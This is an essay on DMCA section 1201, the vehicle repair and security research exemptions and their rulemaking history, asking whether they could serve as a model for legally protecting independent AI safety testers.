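# The DMCA exemption for vehicle software as a model for protecting third-party AI safety testing

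## What the DMCA forbids and how exemptions are granted

The US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. Section 1201 of the act makes it unlawful to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyrighted works include the software that runs a car or tractor, which is often locked, so section 1201 can prevent owners from repairing their own machines. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may suspend the ban for particular works and uses. One current exemption lets people bypass the locks on vehicle software to diagnose, repair or modify the vehicle.

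Researchers who test AI systems without the developer's invitation also want legal protection. In the exemption round that ended in October 2024, the Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI "trustworthiness" research, which tests for failures such as bias or harmful output rather than for security flaws. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Office said that the refusal was not a comment on the policy behind such research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". Can the working exemption for car owners serve as a model for protecting AI testers, who have none, whether within copyright law or elsewhere?

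Third-party testing is the evaluation of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer. Much of it is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, and testers reach it through an account that the provider can close. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model.

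A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people who meet stated conditions. A legal safe harbour protects them from liability or a lawsuit, and a technical safe harbour protects them from losing their accounts or access. Testers also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The CFAA is separate from copyright law, so an exemption from section 1201 does not exempt testers from it.

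### The ban on circumvention

Section 1201 mainly prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Official texts call such a measure a "technological protection measure" (TPM), or more plainly, an "access control." The U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, the published text of the statute, defines it as a measure that in its ordinary operation requires some information, process or treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Passwords and encryption are familiar examples. The Office's slide overview, *Section 1201 of Title 17*, defines circumvention to include descrambling, decrypting, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure without the copyright owner's authority.

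Consent must therefore come from the copyright owner, which for tractor software is normally the manufacturer or one of its suppliers. The farmer who bought the tractor cannot give that consent.

Separate anti-trafficking provisions forbid people to make, import, offer or provide tools and services for circumvention. The Librarian's 2021 final rule, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (Federal Register, 2021), describes two such provisions. Section 1201(a)(2) covers tools that defeat access controls, such as the password on a media file. Section 1201(b) covers tools that defeat measures protecting the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as technology that stops a file from being copied. Congress banned the tools for circumventing copy controls but not the act itself. The Librarian can grant exemptions only from the ban on the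 act of circumventing access controls, so an exemption can permit someone to circumvent an access control while it remains unlawful for anyone to sell that person the tools or services to do it.

The ban can apply even when the person who breaks the lock does not go on to infringe copyright. Copyright infringement is a separate wrong with its own defences. The main one is fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. The text of the ban does not mention what happens after the lock is open. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Tucker Law, therefore warns readers not to assume that fair use settles a question about circumvention.

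Appeals courts have disagreed about whether circumvention must be connected to infringement to violate the ban. The Federal Circuit required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), but the Ninth Circuit declined to require one in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). The exemption procedure makes more sense under the Ninth Circuit's reading, because its purpose is to identify people whom the ban keeps from *noninfringing* uses, and there would be few such people if the ban applied only to infringers.

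Van der Sar, in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*, describes how customers who had bought discs with a bundled digital copy lost that copy when the anime streaming service Funimation closed its app and website in April 2024. The films are still on the discs, but making a replacement copy requires bypassing the disc's encryption, which is unlawful unless an exemption applies. Whether the replacement would infringe copyright is debatable, and the Copyright Office has asked petitioners to argue the point, but the ban on bypassing encryption would apply even if the copy did not infringe.

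### Penalties

Section 1203 of the same chapter lets anyone injured by a violation sue in federal court. The court can issue an injunction, impound devices, and award costs and attorney's fees. Claimants may choose either their actual losses plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Statutory damages for circumvention and trafficking range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer or performance of a service. A court may triple the award against someone who commits another violation within three years of a judgment. It may also reduce or cancel damages if the violator did not know, and had no reason to know, that they were breaking the law.

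The modest damages per act can add up, depending on what a court counts as one act. If it counted each run of an automated script as a separate act, a thousand runs would expose the researcher to between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

Criminal liability under section 1204 is narrower than civil liability because it requires that the person acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both. For later offences, the maximums double to $1 million and ten years. The criminal provision does not apply to nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions, or to public broadcasters. An academic who publishes findings without payment faces little risk of prosecution under this section, and a consultancy that sells its test results faces more, but either can be sued in a civil court.

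### The permanent exemptions

Congress wrote several permanent exemptions into the statute itself. Some are for libraries, law enforcement and personal privacy. Three seem at first to cover people who take software apart to find its flaws.

Section 1201(f) permits reverse engineering, the study of a finished program to learn how it works. The person must have lawfully obtained the right to use the program, and their sole purpose must be to identify what an independently created program needs to work with it. The section does not cover someone who is looking for a defect and has no second program to connect.

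Section 1201(g) is a separate exemption for encryption research, which it treats as the study of flaws in the encryption applied to copyrighted works. Researchers must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, must need the circumvention for their research, and must have tried in good faith to get permission beforehand. A court also considers, among other things, whether they have suitable training or employment, whether they shared their findings in a way that advances knowledge rather than infringement, and whether they notified the copyright owner of those findings.

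The exemption for security testing, section 1201(j), comes closest to covering what AI safety testers do. It allows access to a computer, system or network solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, and it requires authorisation from the computer's owner or operator. In deciding whether the exemption applies, a court considers whether the tester used the results only to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer, and whether the tester handled them without helping anyone infringe copyright or break the law.

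The last two provisions are hard for researchers to rely on. Someone testing a device bought in a shop can presumably authorise the test as its owner, but someone probing a company's server needs that company's permission. Both provisions also cease to apply if the act breaks another law, and they expressly name the CFAA. Because a court weighs several of the factors after the event, a researcher cannot be sure of protection during the work. None of the three provisions mentions failures other than flaws in security or encryption. Researchers who found this too narrow petitioned the Librarian, and the current list of temporary exemptions in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* accordingly has a separate entry for good-faith security research, which would be largely unnecessary if section 1201(j) adequately protected that research.

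### The triennial rulemaking

Congress intended the proceeding for granting temporary exemptions to be a "fail-safe", a term repeated in the most recent final rule (Federal Register, 2024). Its purpose is to keep the ban from preventing the public's lawful uses of copyrighted works. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, runs the proceeding and recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts them.

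The rulemaking begins with a notice of inquiry inviting petitions. A petition for a new exemption can be very short. In the current notice, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office asks for a plain description of the works, the devices or services that hold them, the purpose, the users and the barrier they face. Petitioners submit legal argument and evidence later. At this stage the Register rejects only petitions that fail the statute's threshold requirements, such as three in 2014 that the Register had no legal power to grant.

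The Office next groups the petitions into proposed classes and publishes them in a notice of proposed rulemaking, without draft regulatory wording. Three rounds of written comment follow. In the first, supporters must submit their complete case, including all legal arguments and evidence, and neutral parties may also comment. Opponents comment in the second. In the third, supporters and neutral parties may reply, but they may not raise new issues or evidence.

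The Office holds public hearings, now online, to clarify issues left unclear by the written record. Participants may demonstrate a technology at the hearings but may not raise new arguments. Afterwards, the Office can send participants written questions and meet with them privately under its disclosure rules. The Register must also consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, before sending the Librarian a written recommendation with proposed regulatory text. The Register need not agree with the NTIA. The Librarian considers the recommendation and issues the final rule.

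The proceeding is small for a federal one with national effect. In the 2023–24 cycle the Office received eleven petitions for new or expanded exemptions, sorted them into seven classes and received about fifty submissions in response. Forty-one people, speaking for nineteen groups, took part in three days of hearings in April 2024. The NTIA sent its views on 24 September, and the final rule took effect on 28 October.

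### What a petitioner has to prove

The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The record must show, to that standard, that over the next three years the ban will adversely affect users' ability to make noninfringing uses of a particular class of copyrighted works. The petitioner must therefore identify both a class of works and a noninfringing use of them. The harm must also come from the ban on circumvention itself, because the statute requires that users suffer it "by virtue of such prohibition". An obstacle that comes from a contract or another statute does not count.

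The Register and the Librarian weigh five statutory factors:

- the availability of copyrighted works for use;
- their availability for nonprofit archival, preservation and educational purposes;
- the effect of the ban on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research;
- the effect of circumvention on the market for the works or on their value;
- any other factor the Librarian considers appropriate.

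The third factor explicitly mentions research, which helps a petitioner who wants to test something. Copyright owners usually base their objections on the fourth, market harm. That factor also helps explain why exemptions tend to have so many conditions, since the Register may define a class by its use or its users to limit the harm. The vehicle exemption, for example, covers only diagnosis, repair and modification.

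### Renewal

An exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian adopts it again. Since the seventh proceeding, which finished in 2018, the Office has used a streamlined procedure to renew exemptions that nobody seriously contests. The petitioner writes a paragraph or two on the continuing need and signs a declaration, from personal knowledge, that no material change in the facts or the law has undermined the original record. The petitioner can only ask to renew the exemption as it stands. Anyone who wants to widen it must file a new petition and build a new record.

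Opponents can stop a streamlined renewal only with "meaningful opposition", which means evidence of new legal or factual developments that make the old record unreliable. Speculation and complaints about how particular people use the exemption do not count. The test is lenient for petitioners. For years, the petitions to renew an exemption for multimedia e-books have relied on a single author's continuing series, and the Office has only suggested more detail next time. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg (2026) describes a typical renewal. He asked in August for renewal of an exemption that lets people use other companies' materials in 3D printers, nobody objected, and by 28 October the Office had announced that it intended to renew.

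### The 2026–27 cycle

The tenth proceeding is now under way, with the following calendar.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Notice of inquiry |
| 24 August 2026 | Deadline for all petitions |
| 28 September 2026 | Deadline for comments on renewal petitions |
| 28 October 2026 | Notice of proposed rulemaking, with ten classes |
| 7 December 2026 | First-round comments due, from supporters and neutral parties |
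| 22 February 2027 | Opposition comments due |
| 22 March 2027 | Reply comments due |
| Spring 2027 | Public hearings |
| October 2027 | New three-year term begins, running to October 2030 |

The U.S. Copyright Office's web page *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports forty-three renewal petitions and says the Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption but one. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investor newsletter, reports twenty-five petitions for new or expanded exemptions, more than twice the number in the previous cycle. The exemptions for vehicle repair and good-faith security research are both on course for renewal, although the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, raised concerns about the one for vehicle repair.

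Medical device repair is the exception, and it illustrates what meaningful opposition takes. AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, filed sworn declarations from industry executives. It argued that servicing software and maintenance documents are different works from the software that runs the machine in clinical use, that they have different locks, and that manufacturers license and sell them separately. The Office found that the new evidence might cast doubt on the old record. It did not decide whether AdvaMed was right, but the possible doubt was enough to send the exemption through the full process as if it were new.

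AI has also come up in this cycle, but in connection with training rather than testing. Gayed recounts that the Office told the Association of American Publishers that an existing exemption for text and data mining allows circumvention to compile training data for AI models. That exemption covers the use of books and films by researchers at nonprofit universities, and doesn't give anyone a right to probe the models trained on them.

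The division of labour between the Register and the Librarian may change. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, which would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office, move several powers to the Register and make the Register a presidential appointee. In *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) opposed the bill, arguing that it would make the Office more political.

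The deadline for proposing exemptions, the most important date for AI testers, passed on 24 August 2026. The Copyright Office need not accept a late petition without good cause, so a proposal not filed by then will ordinarily have to wait for the next proceeding. If proceedings continue every three years, an exemption granted there would begin in October 2030.

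## What the vehicle software exemption permits

The vehicle exemption is paragraph (b)(13) in the federal regulation listing the exemptions that the Librarian of Congress adopted in October 2024. The Librarian first granted it in 2015, over the objections of carmakers and the farm machinery manufacturer John Deere, and has widened it twice since. Much of its wording makes sense only as an answer to those objections.

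### The current text

The exemption, as printed in the Federal Register, applies to a "lawfully acquired motorized land vehicle or marine vessel". Its examples are personal cars and boats, commercial vehicles and vessels, and mechanised agricultural vehicles and vessels. It does not mention aircraft. It also does not expressly require ownership, so it may cover someone who leases a car.

The program must be contained in the vehicle and must control how the vehicle functions. In practice, this means the software in electronic control units, the small computers that run the engine, brakes, transmission and other systems. The clause does not cover software on a manufacturer's server or, on a plain reading, the diagnostic program that a dealer runs on a laptop. The exemption for medical devices also covers "related data files", but the vehicle exemption does not mention them.

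The permitted purposes are the "diagnosis, repair, or lawful modification" of a vehicle or vessel function. The exemption for consumer devices covers only diagnosis, maintenance and repair, and it defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them. A car owner may also change how the car works, for example by retuning the engine for towing or recalibrating the speedometer for larger tyres. The word "lawful" excludes changes that another law forbids, such as switching off the emissions controls.

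Circumvention must also be "a necessary step" towards one of these purposes. New cars sold in the United States have had a standard diagnostic port since 1996, and anyone with a cheap reader can get basic fault codes from it, so reading those codes does not require circumvention. The exemption is useful when a control unit will not accept a replacement part or clear a fault without an authorisation that only the manufacturer or its dealers can give. The regulation does not define necessity further or expressly require the owner to try the dealer first.

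The paragraph does not specify who may do the work, so an owner can get help from a mechanic or a neighbour who understands the software. This omission is deliberate, as the history below explains.

Two exclusions protect other copyrighted material. The exemption leaves out programs "accessed through a separate subscription service", which would include the software behind a paid satellite radio or navigation service. It also does not apply when someone circumvents a lock to gain unauthorised access to other copyrighted works. The exemption therefore covers a repairer who must pass through the entertainment system to reach a faulty control unit, but not someone who opens that system to copy the films on it.

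A closing sentence adds that the exemption is no defence under other laws, including environmental and transport regulations.

### The 2015 dispute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for an exemption covering vehicles in general, and a law clinic at the University of Southern California asked for one covering farm machinery. They argued that control units had taken over functions that owners once adjusted with hand tools, and that manufacturers had locked the code with encryption, disabled ports and password-like exchanges between the unit and the service tool. Owners therefore had to visit an authorised dealer or buy expensive approved equipment. A farmer whose harvester stopped mid-harvest could lose part of the crop while waiting for the dealer's technician.

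The petitioners argued that copying and changing the code would not infringe copyright, both because it was fair use and because section 117 of the Copyright Act allowed it. That section lets the owner of a copy of a program copy or adapt it when that is an essential step in using the program with a machine.

Deere and General Motors answered the second argument by disputing that buyers were "owners" of the software. Deere contended that someone who buys a tractor does not own the copy of the software inside it, but receives an implied licence to use it for the life of the machine. General Motors made much the same point about cars. This became the best-known part of the dispute because it seemed to mean that farmers did not fully own their tractors. It was less decisive legally than it sounded, because fair use would remain available even if the manufacturers were right and section 117 did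 not apply. The Register made that distinction in the same proceeding when she dealt with unlocking mobile phones, and the final rule in the Federal Register (2015) records her reasoning that fair use, unlike section 117, is not limited to a program's owner.

The carmakers also argued that nobody needed the exemption because, in a January 2014 agreement, they had promised independent garages the same diagnostic tools and information that they sold to their dealers. A similar argument succeeded against an exemption for repairing video game consoles, which the Register declined to recommend in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015). Manufacturers offered out-of-warranty repairs or replacements for $99 to $149, the petitioners could offer repairs without circumvention, and nobody had identified a console that couldn't be fixed in one of these ways. The vehicle petitioners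 had stronger evidence of need, particularly for farm machinery, which the carmakers' agreement did not cover.

Deere also warned that people who broke into a vehicle's software might use its entertainment system to play or copy music unlawfully. A manufacturer had reason to raise this objection because the Register had found in 2012 that the locks on video game consoles protected the games as well as the console's own software, and that breaking them, even for good reasons, tended to foster piracy. The same objection would apply to a car if its locks protected entertainment content as well as the vehicle's software.

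Carmakers meanwhile tried to keep vehicles out of other proposed exemptions. According to the Federal Register, General Motors and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade association, intervened over a proposal to unlock mobile internet hotspots solely to exclude the hotspots built into cars. The petitioners agreed, and the Librarian limited the exemption to "portable" devices. The Alliance opposed a vaguer proposal for "consumer machines" because it might cover cars and trucks. Carmakers' representatives also commented on a proposal about tablets and other "mobile computing devices", in case the term was read to include cars.

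The objections that most affected the exemption's timing came from other government agencies. In July 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to the Copyright Office to oppose the exemption. It said that owners often alter engine software to get more power or better fuel economy, and that such changes can raise emissions and violate the Clean Air Act. It also argued that the locks helped prevent illegal tampering and that existing rules already required manufacturers to share the information needed for emissions repairs. The Department of Transportation worried about safety, since the same kind of access could let an owner alter software that controls braking or steering.

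The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the Register of Copyrights, thought that concerns like these should be addressed elsewhere. Its *Sixth Triennial Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015) devotes two of its four general observations to non-copyright policy issues and to manufacturers' use of access controls for non-copyright purposes. The agency urged the Copyright Office to keep to copyright questions and supported an exemption for vehicles.

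The Register recommended the exemption and the Librarian adopted it on 28 October 2015, with restrictions that answered most of the objectors in part:

- Only the "authorized owner" of the vehicle could circumvent the lock.
- Programs designed mainly for entertainment or telematics, the exchange of data between a vehicle and outside computers, were outside the exemption.
- The circumvention could not violate any other applicable law, including the two agencies' regulations.
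- Nobody could begin until twelve months after the rule took effect.

The delay gave the agencies time to prepare, but it took up a third of the exemption's term. The exemption was limited to owners because the Register saw a tension between letting people circumvent on others' behalf and the anti-trafficking provisions, which forbid circumvention services. She also noted that Congress had passed a law in 2014 to let third parties unlock phones for their owners, and inferred that mechanics would need a similar law to do the same for car owners.

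The Electronic Frontier Foundation declared a victory, but others were less impressed. IP Intelligence Report's *The Give and Take of the 2015 Library of Congress Sec 1201* (2015) called the exemptions wonderful for people able to hack their own vehicles, but of no use to anyone who needed to hire help. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that a mechanic who did the work would break the law even with the owner's permission. It also predicted that carmakers could use the year's delay to merge other systems with the entertainment system, which would place them outside the exemption.

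### The Volkswagen case

One of the largest carmakers was already using locked software to cheat on emissions when regulators warned that owners might cheat if the software were unlocked.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. The engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on American roads. According to the results, published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road too.

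The engineers had found a discrepancy but did not accuse anyone of fraud. The EPA and California's air regulator pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but emissions were still too high in further tests in California. Volkswagen admitted the truth to the regulators in September 2015, after they made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Its engine software used signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure to recognise an official test. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. On 18 September 2015, the date on the NTIA's advice about the exemptions, the EPA announced the violation and said it affected about 482,000 cars in the United States.

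Supporters of open vehicle software cited the Volkswagen scandal. It damages the EPA's argument that software locks protect air quality, because a lock cannot restrain the manufacturer that controls it. It is weaker evidence that section 1201 hid the fraud, because the researchers who first caught Volkswagen measured exhaust on the road. They did not break a lock or read the software, so they needed no exemption. Access to the code was useful later, when computer scientists in Germany and California examined the engine software and published an account in 2017 of how it recognised a test. The road test has a fairly close parallel in AI, where a tester can send prompts to a hosted model and study the answers without seeing its parameters.

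### The changes of 2018 and 2021

The Librarian has since removed several of the 2015 restrictions. The table compares the three versions of the wording.

| | 2015 | 2018 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Motorised land vehicles, including farm vehicles | The same | Land vehicles and marine vessels |
| Who may circumvent | The authorised owner | Nobody specified | Nobody specified |
| Programs left out | Those designed mainly for telematics or entertainment | Those accessed through a separate subscription service | The same |
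| Circumventing to gain unauthorised access to other works | No separate clause | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Start | After twelve months | At once | At once |

The most important change in 2018 was the removal of the phrase "authorised owner", which opened the exemption to lessees and to people who help an owner. Few people can rewrite a control unit's software, so a right that each owner had to exercise alone was of little use to most of them. The Register did not decide whether a garage that charges for such help violates the anti-trafficking provisions.

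The change to the excluded programs partly supports Public Knowledge's warning. By 2018 manufacturers had integrated vehicle systems so closely that a repairer might be unable to reach a faulty function without going through the telematics or entertainment unit. This doesn't show that any of them did so to escape the exemption, since there were ordinary engineering reasons for it. The Register responded by replacing the exclusion of a whole category of programs with the narrower limits on subscription services and on the repairer's purpose, which let repairers reach the fault while keeping music and films protected.

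In 2021 the Librarian of Congress added boats and other marine vessels to the exemption. According to the Federal Register, the Register of Copyrights had concluded that the ban on circumvention was likely to impede the diagnosis, repair and lawful modification of vessels, as it did for land vehicles. At the next renewal, nobody offered evidence for treating vessels and land vehicles differently.

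Showing that devices are similar is not always enough to win an exemption for all of them. In 2024 Public Knowledge and iFixit, a company that publishes repair guides and sells parts, asked for an exemption covering all commercial and industrial equipment. They offered four representative examples, and the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission supported the request. The Register found enough evidence for only one of the examples, retail-level food preparation equipment, and recommended an exemption for that alone. The vehicle exemption is broad enough to include both cars and combine harvesters because petitioners built up a record over several rulemaking cycles.

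The Register also became less deferential to other regulators. In 2015, the Register recommended a year's delay for their benefit. By 2021, when opponents of medical device repair raised the Food and Drug Administration's standards, the Register replied that the Office "generally does not consider other regulatory schemes" because the proceeding is about copyright. The Register repeated this in 2024. Users must still obey other agencies' rules, but those agencies' concerns are no longer much of an argument against an exemption.

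### The 2024 exemption for operational data

Modern vehicles record data such as location, fuel consumption, engine hours and faults. A lorry fleet owner may want this data to plan maintenance, and an independent garage may want it to find an intermittent fault. The repair exemption did not clearly cover someone who wanted the data to monitor a vehicle that needed no repair.

Petitioners therefore asked for a separate exemption, which the Librarian adopted in 2024 as paragraph (b)(14). It allows circumvention so that people can "access, store, and share operational data, including diagnostic and telematics data". It covers the same kinds of vehicles and vessels as the repair exemption and has the same exclusions for subscription services and other copyrighted works. Unlike the repair exemption, it lists its beneficiaries as owners, lessees and "those acting on their behalf". It also omits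 the repair exemption's phrase about a necessary step.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposed the proposal, as did associations of equipment manufacturers, manufacturers in general, and the film, music and games industries. They argued that owners could already get enough data, partly through the repair exemption, and that the proposal was too broad and endangered safety, privacy and trade secrets. Citing the repair exemption was slightly awkward for the carmakers, because the Alliance's predecessor had fought the 2015 proposals, including that one.

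According to the Federal Register, the Register of Copyrights disagreed with opponents of the exemption. She found that the proposed uses of the data were likely to be noninfringing, that the alternatives did not adequately solve the problem, and that access would not harm the market for the vehicle's software. The NTIA had wanted the text to include the word "analyze" as well, but the final wording omits it. An owner who may lawfully obtain and store the data hardly needs an exemption from section 1201 to study it, since analysis does not require bypassing any further access controls.

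### Why repair is a noninfringing use

Every repair exemption depends on the claim that repairing software-controlled machines does not infringe copyright. In 2015, the Register concluded that the copying and alteration involved in repairing vehicle software might be noninfringing under fair use, section 117, or both. Later repair exemptions have drawn on that analysis, and the fair use part has since come before an appeals court.

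Courts judge fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used, and the effect on the market for the work. A use that serves a new purpose is "transformative", which counts in its favour. The D.C. Circuit's decision of 1 September 2026, reproduced in LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), examines the repair reasoning in more detail than any other court decision. It concerned the exemption for medical devices, which the Librarian adopted in 2021, relying partly on earlier repair exemptions.

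Two trade associations of device makers sued in February 2022. The district court dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it in 2024, holding that exemptions are subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful agency decisions. The district court then ruled for the Library of Congress in July 2025, and the associations appealed again. Judge Childs wrote the opinion upholding the exemption.

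The manufacturers' associations mainly argued that independent repair companies use repair software for its original purpose, which is to repair machines. They relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that the first factor is likely to weigh against fair use when a commercial use shares the purpose of the original work. The court reviewing the Librarian's decision answered that the software at issue operates the device, so its original purpose is to run a working machine. The Librarian could reasonably regard using that software as a tool to fix a broken machine as a new purpose.

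The associations now described a separate body of repair software with its own market, but they had given the Copyright Office no evidence of it. One of them had told the Office that the imaging software had no market independent of the devices.

The court held that charging for repairs did not defeat the repair companies' claim of fair use, because their customers pay for labour and expertise and the companies do not sell copies of the software. The associations compared the companies to someone who copies a film illegally and sells tickets to a screening. Judge Childs rejected the analogy because the ticket seller sells the film itself and has not repaired anything.

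The remaining factors were easier to resolve. Both sides accepted that the software was functional, so it is further from the core of copyright than a novel or a song. Repairers might copy an entire program, but copying a whole work can be justified when a valid purpose requires it, and the Register had given this factor little weight. On market harm, manufacturers may well lose servicing revenue to independent competitors. The court held that this loss is in the market for repairs, while copyright protects the market for the software, and that repairers do not keep copies for use on other devices or make competing products from them.

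Most of this fits cars and tractors well. Their control software is functional, buyers get it with the machine, and a garage that repairs a gearbox does not compete with the manufacturer in selling software. But the ruling calls for caution for two reasons. First, the court was reviewing an agency's decision, and it stressed that "this is not a copyright infringement case". Second, it decided that the Librarian had acted lawfully and reasonably on the evidence in the record, so a different record could lead to a different result. The declarations about separate servicing software that device makers filed in the current cycle matter for this second reason.

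The other reason is specific to vehicles. The medical exemption covers diagnosis, maintenance and repair, and the court's reasoning about a new purpose depends on turning a broken device into a working one, which a driver who retunes a working engine does not do. The Register's finding that modification can be fair use may still be right, because the driver is adapting a functional program for a machine they already have, but the 2026 decision does not directly support that finding. Market harm could also become harder to dismiss if carmakers sell more features as separate software. The subscription exclusion addresses part of that problem, but perhaps not features sold for a single payment.

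### Renewal in 2026

In the cycle that ended in 2024, the Librarian renewed the repair exemption, without opposition, at the request of iFixit and MEMA, an association of vehicle parts suppliers. MEMA reported that its members saw the exemption protecting consumer choice and competition "while mitigating risks to intellectual property and vehicle safety". This testimony is useful because parts suppliers have intellectual property of their own to protect, though they also have a commercial interest in independent repair.

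MEMA asked again in 2026, in its *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. This time the Alliance for Automotive Innovation raised concerns, but they evidently did not amount to meaningful opposition. Gayed reports that the Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing both the repair exemption and the operational data exemption in their present form.

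## The exemption for good-faith security research

On 28 October 2015, the Librarian of Congress adopted an exemption for good-faith security research alongside the repair exemption. It lets people bypass access controls to look for security flaws in software, and at first it covered cars, consumer devices and medical implants. It is closer to AI testing than the repair exemption is, because its users are looking for faults. Security researchers may buy a machine only to attack it, and their work does little good until the manufacturer or the public hears about the result, whereas a repairer can get a machine working again without telling anyone what was wrong with it. Manufacturers also have a different reason to object to security research, because it can cause a recall, while independent repair takes some of their servicing revenue.

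### The 2015 requests

The Librarian had already allowed security research on copy-protected music CDs in 2006 and on PC video games in 2010, but only into flaws caused by the access controls themselves. In 2015 researchers asked for much more. A group of academics wanted to study programs on every kind of device, the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted access to vehicle software, and a coalition of patients and researchers wanted access to medical implants such as pacemakers.

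The U.S. Copyright Office's 2015 recommendation set out the evidence on cars, which included weaknesses in remote unlocking and wireless tyre-pressure sensors. The Foundation also pointed to programming errors that could let an attacker control a vehicle remotely, and to a defect that made a car accelerate unexpectedly and led to a fatal accident.

The researchers argued that their work was fair use because they copied the software to study it, which is not its intended purpose, because they were interested more in its functions than in its creative elements, and because nobody would buy a research paper as a substitute for a car's control program. The Register agreed that the research was probably noninfringing. Opponents said that exposing flaws would erode public confidence in their products. She answered that any such harm came from the defects, not from the researchers' access, and that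 correcting flaws might make the software more valuable. An AI developer worried about embarrassing test results could expect much the same answer, at least on market harm.

Safety was a harder issue. General Motors, John Deere and the carmakers' associations opposed the vehicle request, and opponents generally said manufacturers often authorised outside research anyway. The Department of Transportation worried that researchers might not understand the safety consequences of their work or how long a remedy could take. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted the rule to distinguish laboratory tests from tests on devices in clinical use. The Environmental Protection Agency objected for much the same reasons it had objected to the repair exemption.

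The Register counted these concerns against the exemption but found that the other statutory factors mostly favoured it, and recommended it with restrictions. The exemption covered only consumer devices (including voting machines), motorised land vehicles, and medical implants that no patient was using or would use. The academics' wider request would have covered nuclear power plants and air traffic control, but they had offered little evidence on either. Researchers had to wait twelve months before they could begin, except on voting machines.

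### The definition and its conditions

The exemption, now paragraph (b)(18) of the regulation, covers only computer programs. The Register left databases out in 2015 because nobody had shown a need to break into one for security research.

The exemption first requires the researcher to work on either a "lawfully acquired device or machine" on which the program runs, or a computer, system or network whose owner or operator has authorised the work. Someone who buys a second-hand car and tests it at home meets this requirement without asking the manufacturer. Authorisation from an operator is most useful when the operator does not own the copyright in the software. On a plain reading, a hospital can let a researcher test its network even if the company that wrote the software objects. Authorisation is much less useful when the company that wrote the software also runs the system, because that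 company could permit the circumvention without any exemption.

The researcher must also bypass the lock "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research". The definition that follows repeats the word "solely", so a researcher who bypasses the lock partly to copy a competitor's code is not protected. The exemptions for preserving old video games forbid libraries from seeking any commercial advantage, but this one has no such condition, so a consultancy can rely on it.

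The work must consist of testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability". Testing alone is enough, so a researcher who finds nothing still qualifies. The regulation does not define which flaws count as security flaws.

Researchers must work in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. This condition came from the agencies' letters in 2015. It concerns how researchers set up their work, so an unforeseeable accident should not remove the protection, although a court might look closely at the precautions.

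Researchers must use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of device or of the people who use it. Secondary uses are allowed, such as a conference talk that advances the researcher's career, but the exemption would not protect someone who looked for flaws to sell to car thieves. Manufacturers had wanted an express duty to tell them about flaws, so that they had time to fix a flaw before it became widely known. The Register favoured responsible disclosure but found opinion too divided to write a standard for it. She also noted that limits on publishing flaws could raise free speech issues under the First Amendment, which General Motors conceded. The exemption therefore does not require a researcher to warn the manufacturer before publishing.

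Finally, researchers must not use or keep the information in a way that facilitates copyright infringement. Someone who extracted a games console's decryption keys and left them on a public website would probably break this condition, even if they had a good reason for extracting them.

The exemption protects the researcher only from the ban on circumvention. According to its text, qualifying research may still incur liability under other laws, including the CFAA.

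### The changes of 2018 and 2021

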